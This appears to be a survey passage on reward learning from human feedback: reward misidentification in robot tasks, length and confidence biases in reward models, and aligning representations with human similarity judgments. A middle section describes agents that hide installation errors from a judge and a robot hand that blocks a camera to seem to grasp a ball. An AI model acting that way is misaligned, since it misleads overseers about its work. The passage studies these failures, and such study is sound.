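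*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some rewards indistinguishable, but that feedback from environments with different dynamics can tell them apart.

### Accurate reward models, failed robots

In an early study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons per task. The reward models' inputs contained all the information the preferences depended on, along with some irrelevant features.

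| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far above any in that data. The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly all the training examples had approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to favour a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one, so the failures came from the reward rather than the policy search.

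Reward models went wrong in those tests even though no feature was missing. In a separate test on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid from the reward model some of the features that the preferences depended on, including information about the food on the spoon. Success fell from 97% to 4%. (The setup evidently differed from that of the first test, where success with full information was only 60%.) The robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. As the length example predicts, the reward model had put too much weight on the distance, which it still had as an input, and some on a joint angle and two parts of the robot's movement that were unrelated to the true reward.

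A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same features hidden. The robot could feed the person without observing the food, but the reward model could not learn the judge's preferences without that information. Showing that a policy has enough information to do a task therefore doesn't show that the reward model has enough to learn the preference.

In the scratching task, one feature was present in the reward model's inputs but hard to extract. The robot did not learn to scratch with more data, a larger reward model or perfect preferences. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, although the reward model could in principle have computed this from its existing inputs. The next section covers ways to learn such features from people.

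### Length, style and confidence in language models

Language-model reward models have similar problems, with more features involved. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five: length, number of paragraphs, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold text. *UNMASK* (2026), an automatic method for finding shortcuts, searched for such cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, without using a reward model. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest cues involved length or formatting rather than particular words. In another, designed to have neutral labels, a length cue still doubled the odds of one label. In a third, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant, though the method may have been unable to express the right one.

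The direction of the bias varies. The cues in the first of those subsets mostly marked rejected responses, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models for mathematics score shorter answers markedly higher. In the derivation, length receives a negative weight if longer solutions tend to contain more mistakes, because the slope between length and accuracy is then negative.

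According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), most corrections address one bias at a time and need someone to identify it first. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the other biases when one is corrected. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a widely used reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

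| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

With the length penalty, responses got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less often correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score unhedged answers highly, so the model learned to earn reward by sounding confident instead of by writing more. The drop in correct responses may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but it doesn't distinguish between these two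 explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues also argue that developers usually test for such problems on the wrong responses. Benchmarks score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, but the policy trains on responses it generates itself. They prove that every score on the fixed set can be identical whether the correction worked, moved the bias to another feature or went too far, even if the tester knows the true reward. To tell these outcomes apart, developers must train a policy, or at least have one generate many responses and keep the best-scoring one, and then measure several features of the result.

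For example, their reanalysis of a published length correction found that the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Of 30 published works on reducing these biases, none reported enough to rule out that a bias had merely moved. In 12 of them the trained policy improved, but those works did not report the effects on other features.

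### When the judge sees less than the model

So far the judge has used a feature the reward model lacked. Often the reward model instead has information the judge lacks, for example when an AI agent reads files and runs commands that the judge never looks at. Extra detail in the model's representation seemed harmless earlier because some rule could still match all of the expert's labels, but that assumed her labels were correct. A judge who can't see everything may be wrong, and a model that matches her perfectly learns what looks good to her, including her mistakes.

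Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the Bradley-Terry formula to this case. The judge sees observations $o$ and $o'$, such as two log files, and compares the values she expects given her beliefs about what happened:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o']\big)\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the true value of everything the agent did, the expectation uses the judge's beliefs, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better option.

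In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the judge sees only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the agent either never tried it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose not trying is worth 0 to the judge, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If she thinks these two explanations are equally likely, she values a log with no mention of the second installation at −3 and prefers it to one that shows an error. Training on her choices then favours hiding errors, the outcome she would rate lowest if she knew about it. She prefers the log that shows the error only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six.

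Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better than the truly best policy partly because it makes the judge overestimate it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a judge who doubts that it happened will reward an agent for printing a long log, even though she would rather not read one. They prove that a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must show at least one of these faults, provided that a given course of events always produces the same observation.

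A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could account for them. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because even a perfect model of her beliefs can leave the true values undetermined. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, and the judge considers the two equally likely. If she values that log at 5, both outcomes could be worth 5, or the installation without suppression could be worth 0 and the one with it 10. No number of comparisons can show which set of values is right, and an agent trained on the second set would learn to suppress errors.

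### Modelling what the judge believes

Nobody has a belief about every state of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features. Each feature $\omega$ has a value $R_\omega$ to the judge. The true value of a behaviour $\xi$ and her rating of an observation $o$ are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

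where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far the feature is really present and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far she believes it is.

They apply the idea to a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes moved between the ball and the camera instead, and judges watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. Suppose a judge gives such a video a rating of 1. A standard reward model attributes the rating to the hand's real position, so it assigns blocking the view a value of 1. A model that accounts for the judge's false belief attributes the rating to grasping the ball.

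We can't learn the value of blocking the view from that rating, because she never believed she was seeing it. If a second camera showed the blocking clearly and she rated that video 0, both values would be known. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ratings determine the true values if the real features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the judge believes are present across all the observations.

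In practice, nobody can list a judge's features, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can stand in for hers if a linear map translates the richer set into hers in a way that is consistent with her beliefs about each observation. They suggest taking such features from the internal representations of large pretrained models. The work is theoretical, with no experiments. The proposal also requires predicting the judge's mistakes, because a learner using features that described only the facts would again attribute her rating to the hand's real position.

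The alternative is to improve the judge's information by letting her ask the model what happened. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Training the model to answer honestly is difficult because it could learn either to report what its own representation contains about the ball or to predict what the judge would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever her conclusions are right, so training on questions she can easily check doesn't favour honest reporting. They differ when she is mistaken, but then she is likely to mark the honest answer wrong. Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024. They also mention the more modest option of combining many easily obtained judgments based on partial information with a few that are harder to obtain, based on full information.

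### Mismatch or disagreement?

Another view is that most inconsistency in preference data comes from the annotators, who differ in skill, attention and taste. The reliability-aware method by Huang and colleagues, which an earlier section introduced, is a recent version from July 2026. It assumes that every pair of responses has a true preference, which may be a tie, and alternates between inferring those preferences and estimating each annotator's reliability until the estimates settle. It then discards the pairs it infers to be ties and weights the rest by

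$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right) \qquad s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the share of votes for one response, counting reliable annotators more, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With five equally reliable annotators, $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.03 for a 3-to-2 vote. The final weight never falls below 0.5, so a disputed pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

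Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. The scores are win rates against versions of GPT-4, and those in the middle column are adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident judgments removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
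| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The weights alone had almost no effect. Most of the gain came from inferring the preferences again, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. With a different base model, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The results suggest that many disputed comparisons contain little a model can use, but they don't show why the annotators disagreed.

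The method can't detect when the model lacks a feature that all the annotators use, as with the ten birds. In the length example, a panel that agreed about accuracy would vote unanimously, so its comparisons would get the highest weight, but the model would still learn to favour length. Win rates don't show whether this happened.

The two explanations make different predictions, which a developer could test on the same data.

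| Test | If disagreement is the main cause | If a missing feature is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward model's errors on unanimous and split votes | Errors are mostly on split votes | Errors are also common on unanimous votes and cluster on one attribute |
| Collect more comparisons of the same kind | The weight on length shrinks | The weight on length settles above or below zero |
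| Give the reward model the suspected feature, such as the result of a fact-check | Little changes | The weight on length moves towards zero |

We can't tell from a spurious weight in a single reward model whether the judges saw different features or made random errors. Tien and colleagues found that adding random errors to the preferences also made robots fail while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, so noise can produce the same symptoms when data is limited. The second test therefore needs datasets of several sizes.

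The annotators may also like long answers. The pairs that Moya and colleagues call ties could settle this, because the two responses are equally good and differ only in a feature such as length. Any difference between their scores must therefore come from that feature. If annotators choose each response in these pairs about equally often, but the reward model consistently scores the longer one higher, the preference for length came from training. If the annotators choose the longer one too, the reward model has learned their actual preference, and correcting for length would override their judgment.

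## Detecting and reducing the mismatch

A developer has to guess which feature a reward model might be missing before testing for it. A robot can sometimes detect a gap without such a guess by checking whether any objective it can represent explains what a person does. The expert can then help close the gap by demonstrating the feature, judging which items are similar, or explaining her answers in terms the model can detect.

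### Corrections that no available objective explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed this check for a robot arm. The robot describes a path $x$ by a list of features $\Phi(x)$, such as its distance from a table, and assumes that the person wants to minimise a weighted sum of them, $\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)$. It expects her to choose a path with probability

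$$P(x \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\bar{x})}\,d\bar{x}}$$

where the list of weights $\theta$ has length 1. The number $\beta$ measures how closely her choices follow those weights. If $\beta$ is 0, every path is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best path becomes almost certain. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it together with $\theta$. If the most likely $\beta$ is low for every possible $\theta$, no objective the robot can represent explains her behaviour.

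In one test, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
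| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | The laptop objective, with high confidence, from paths that happened to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

In the third row, the most worrying case, the robot did not detect that it lacked a feature because one of its own features was a good substitute, just as colour can substitute for beak shape in the bird model. In the fourth row, the robot had the right feature but defined it differently from the people. It summed the distance from the table along the whole path, so its ideal path dropped to the table at once, whereas people lowered the cup gradually.

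Estimating $\theta$ and $\beta$ together is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the weakest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of joints, which is 7 for this arm, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly people avoid effort in the robot's model. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the robot's only feature is height above the table, and only the downward part of a push changes the height. If someone pushes down with 1 unit of stray sideways force, the difference in the denominator is 1 and $\hat{\beta}$ is 3.5. If they are instead trying to turn a tilted cup upright, they might apply 4 units of force that don't affect the height. The difference is then 16 and $\hat{\beta}$ is 0.22.

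The robot uses $\hat{\beta}$ to estimate the probability $p$ that its features explain the correction, based on earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew. It then updates its weights by

$$\hat{\theta}' = \hat{\theta} - \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big)$$

where $x_R$ is the path it had planned, $x_D$ is the corrected path and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $p = 1$ this is ordinary learning, and with $p = 0$ the robot ignores the correction.

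Another 12 people used this method and a standard one that fixed $\beta$. They corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating $\beta$ brought its final behaviour significantly closer to the target. When it had the feature, the methods performed equally well. Participants' ratings of the two methods differed significantly on whether the robot had learned things they didn't intend, but not on whether it understood the task. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something unintended but doesn't help it learn the task.

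A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person is clumsy, so the check does not cleanly separate mismatch from noise. It also gets weaker as the robot's set of possible objectives grows. Bobu and colleagues point out that a flexible model can fit some objective to almost any single correction, and that the mismatch may show only when no objective fits all the corrections. A large neural network would therefore need much more feedback than this robot before the check revealed a mismatch.

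### Teaching the missing feature directly

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for feature traces when its estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

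A neural network then learns a feature $\phi$ that falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace. For any two positions $s$ and $s'$ on a trace, with $s$ earlier, training raises the probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a feature instead of a reward. The network also learns to give all the starting positions similar values, and all the end positions similar values. Ten traces with 20 recorded positions each provide 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 ties, so a few minutes of guidance can produce a fairly large dataset. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier correction it could not explain to set the weight.

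Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features, using up to 20 traces for the simpler ones and up to 40 for the more complex ones. They tested what it had learned on 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. They report that the method needed less human input than learning a reward from demonstrations of the whole task, and produced rewards that generalised better. A simulation study with non-experts supported this.

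A person could perhaps have used this method to teach the previous section's scratching robot the input it needed. An ornithologist could do something similar by ordering photographs from the stoutest beak to the most slender, but the network would have to learn from the photographs themselves, not just from colour and length.

Learning a feature can go wrong even with rich inputs. The robot's inputs included the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. Accidental correlations between positions and orientations made it surprisingly hard to train on both together, so Bobu and colleagues gave the network only one kind of input for each feature. Someone therefore had to know which kind was relevant, even though this was part of what the robot was supposed to learn from the traces.

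The person also has to know what is missing, be able to demonstrate it, and cover enough different situations. This is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for something like slowing down near objects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that traces teach only the feature, so the robot needs a second kind of feedback to learn how much the feature matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the version for learning from demonstrations, in which the person teaches every feature separately before demonstrating the task. The survey also mentions queries that are closer to comparisons, which a 2023 study used to learn a representation before learning a reward.

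### Retraining a network on human similarity judgments

Someone who can't name the missing feature may still be able to say which items look alike. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced gLocal, which fits a linear transformation of a pretrained vision network's features to people's odd-one-out choices. It penalises changes to which images are nearest neighbours, because people's choices about everyday objects contain information about broad categories but little about finer differences, which the network may already represent well.

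In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) went further and retrained whole networks. Human judgments are too scarce for this, so most of the judgments came from a second network, the teacher.

1. They fitted a linear transformation of the teacher's features to the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, including how uncertain people were. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, with 66.7% as the highest score to expect.
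2. They grouped a large photograph collection into clusters using the teacher's new distances, and drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to match the teacher's judgments of these triplets.

For each triplet, the teacher gives every pair of photographs a probability of being the most similar pair. The student's loss is

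$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{3} p_{sj}\log\frac{p_{sj}}{q_{sj}} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \theta^* - \theta\rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, and $p_{sj}$ and $q_{sj}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for pair $j$ of triplet $s$. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student has the first two the wrong way round, that triplet adds about 0.44 to the sum. The second term keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta^*$, so it doesn't forget what it learned in pretraining.

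To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows agreement with the majority choice when the three photographs came from different categories. Random guessing would match the majority 33% of the time, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time.

| Student network | Original | Trained on an unadjusted teacher | Trained on the human-adjusted teacher |
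|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The middle column separates the effect of human judgments from the effect of copying a strong network. Most of the improvement came from copying for ViT-B, but mainly or entirely from the human judgments for the other three models.

The improvement was smaller when all three photographs came from the same category. DINOv2 rose from 57.7% to 62.2%, and DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%. On an older set of similarity ratings, retraining was not clearly better than simpler adjustments for fruit, furniture or vegetables, possibly because THINGS contains fewer of these than of animals and vehicles. An ornithologist comparing finches needs fine distinctions within one category, so judgments from the general public may not help her model much.

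Retraining also made the networks more useful for other tasks. With one labelled image per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, in one case reaching 2.7 times its original value. Accuracy rose for every network on four tests in which the training and test images showed different kinds of the same thing, such as different breeds of dog. On photographs chosen to fool vision models, it rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. On blurred or noisy images and on artistic renditions, accuracy rose slightly on average but fell slightly for the SigLIP networks.

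Some of these gains probably come from the teacher's extensive pretraining. But the teacher itself improved on the four tests after training on its own adjusted judgments, which suggests that the human data contributed.

These results bear on Sucholutsky and Griffiths's warning that raising alignment from low to medium could make a model worse. ViT-B's agreement with the THINGS judgments rose from 35%, which is near chance, to 60%, and its accuracy rose on all four tests. But 60% is close to the maximum, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model whose alignment stopped rising halfway.

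Retraining also raised the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 on triplets from different categories. The higher correlation is useful for judging when to trust a model, but it could be a drawback in active learning, because the model would then query the items its expert finds hardest.

### A shared vocabulary of attributes

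An expert can also give reasons for her similarity judgments, using attributes that the model has learned to detect. In *Interactively Guiding Semi-Supervised Clustering via Attribute-based Explanations*, Lad and Parikh asked people whether two photographs belonged together and had them choose the reason from a list. Someone might separate two scenes because one is natural and the other isn't, or two faces because one person is much older.

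Each reason produces many constraints. Suppose the ornithologist separates two birds because only one has a stout beak, and a detector finds stout beaks in 40 of 100 photographs. The algorithm then adds a cannot-link constraint between each of those 40 birds and each of the other 60, for a total of 2,400. If she says two birds belong together because both have stout beaks and streaked breasts, the algorithm links every pair of birds that have both attributes. If she separates two birds because they differ in degree, such as in age, the algorithm separates only pairs that differ more than those two.

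Lad and Parikh tested this on photographs of scenes, shoes and faces, with three clustering algorithms. Clustering accuracy rose by 15% to 20% over the first 100 answers, and the same improvement would have taken 20 times as many plain constraints. An answer with a reason took about 17 seconds, compared with 5 for a plain one. Even so, reaching 70% accuracy on the shoes using reasons took only 40% of the time it would have taken using plain answers about random pairs.

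On average, 86% of the generated cannot-links and 60% of the must-links were correct. If the photographs fall into six equal groups, random pairing would get about 83% of cannot-links and 17% of must-links right, so the must-links improved more on chance. Errors could come from the detectors, from people and detectors applying a word differently, or from reasons that held for the two photographs but not for the whole collection. Giving less weight to constraints from uncertain detectors usually helped.

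The vocabulary was also so limited that answers 20 to 100 added only 13% as many new constraints as the first 20 had. Someone has to choose the attributes and train the detectors in advance, which requires labelled examples of each attribute. If the list omits beak shape, the ornithologist has to pick a less accurate reason.

Concept bottleneck models build in a vocabulary shared with the expert. One part of the network scores named concepts, such as "stout beak", and another part predicts the label from those scores alone. The expert can see and correct the scores. If the model labels a finch a warbler because it scored "stout beak" too low, she can raise that score, and the label may change.

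This only works if each score measures only the concept it is named after, and accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that. Suppose a network learns to predict the concept and the species together, and gives "stout beak" a score of 0.9 for a yellow species with a stout beak and 0.6 for a brown one. Both scores are above 0.5, so both beak predictions are correct. But the second part of the network can tell the species apart by whether the score is above 0.75, so the score also carries information about colour. If the ornithologist raises a brown bird's score from 0.6 to 1 because its beak is stout, the model will classify the bird as the yellow species. A developer can check for this problem by replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers. If species accuracy falls sharply, the scores were probably carrying information besides the named concepts.

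### Training for labels and similarity together

A network can also learn labels and human similarity judgments at the same time, without named concepts. Liu and colleagues did this for systems that help people decide by showing them similar past cases. Their loss is

$$\lambda\left[-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\left[\sum_{(r,a,b)} \max\big(d(r,a) - d(r,b) + 1,\; 0\big)\right]$$

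The first part rewards correct labels. The second is a triplet loss like German and Jacobs's, with a margin of 1. It uses triplets in which a person judged that item $a$ is more like $r$ than $b$ is. $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

They tested this with crowdworkers who had to tell butterflies from moths or decide whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. Other crowdworkers had supplied 4,000 triplets for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. For each new image, participants saw the most similar training image from each class, according to the network, but not the network's prediction. The table shows how often participants were right.

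| Images shown for comparison | Butterflies and moths | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| One random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest images, network trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest images, network trained on labels and triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The labels-only networks were about 97% accurate on both tasks, but the butterfly examples they retrieved were less helpful than random ones. Yet when people were shown one image from each network, they chose the jointly trained network's as more similar only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Those comparisons only used images from the class the network had predicted. Participants who were classifying also needed a suitable image from the other class, which may be where joint training helped most.

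The method works less well when human similarity judgments conflict with the labels. Liu and colleagues tested this with the fictional insects and simulated judges described earlier. In each row below, the first column shows how accurate a judge would be if she gave each insect the label of its nearest neighbour, as measured by her own distances. The other columns show her accuracy when she chose between the images each network retrieved.

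| Judge's own accuracy | Labels only | Labels and all triplets | Labels and filtered triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 92.5% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Training on all of a judge's triplets made the retrieved images less helpful unless the judge's sense of similarity matched the labels perfectly. Filtering removed the triplets in which the judge had matched an insect with one from another class instead of one from its own. This restored the benefit, except for the judges whose distances were least relevant to the task.

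Filtering requires the correct label for every image in a triplet, so it doesn't work for a collection that is mostly unlabelled. The filter does more than add information about labels. When the triplets came from the labels alone, accuracy was 72.3%, well below the labels-only network's 89.7% for the same judge. When each triplet compared two candidates of the same class, and so contained no information about labels, accuracy was 96.0%.

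### What a human-like representation can lose

People ignore some properties that predict the right answer, so a model that copies their sense of similarity could lose useful information. For example, some of the diseased sugar beet leaves described earlier looked healthy in ordinary photographs. If a network exactly matched a plant scientist's similarity judgments, it would put those leaves at the same points as healthy ones, and no rule could then separate them. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable, because human judgments contain errors and contradictions.

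The usual reply is that a network can approximately match people's similarity judgments and keep the rest of its own representation. On the fictional insects, a network trained only on labels was 99.8% accurate and predicted 67% of the judge's triplets, while a jointly trained one was 99.5% accurate and predicted 97%. In this simple case, joint training gave the network a more human-like sense of similarity with almost no loss of accuracy.

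A single representation can match a scientist's similarity judgments and still separate infected leaves from healthy ones. Suppose the first coordinate describes how a leaf looks and the second describes an infection that people can't see. A healthy leaf is at (0, 0), an infected leaf that looks the same is at (0, 0.1), and a healthy leaf that looks different is at (2, 0). The scientist judges the first leaf to be more like the second than the third. The first leaf is 0.1 from the second and 2 from the third, so the triplet part of the loss is zero. A classifier can still detect the infection from the second coordinate.

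But the healthy leaf's nearest neighbour is now an infected one. Any method that relies on distances, such as label propagation or nearest-neighbour retrieval, would treat the two leaves as nearly identical, and a classifier with only a few labels might miss such a small difference. Filtering would remove this triplet because it matches a healthy leaf with an infected one, but a project with too few labels to filter could easily keep it.

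Another option is to keep two representations, one for predicting labels and one for modeling human similarity judgments. Liu and colleagues object that the system would justify its predictions with examples that had nothing to do with how it made them, which they call persuasion rather than justification. The objection is less relevant if the system uses the second representation only to choose a varied set of items for the expert to label, since it isn't telling her why it gave an answer.
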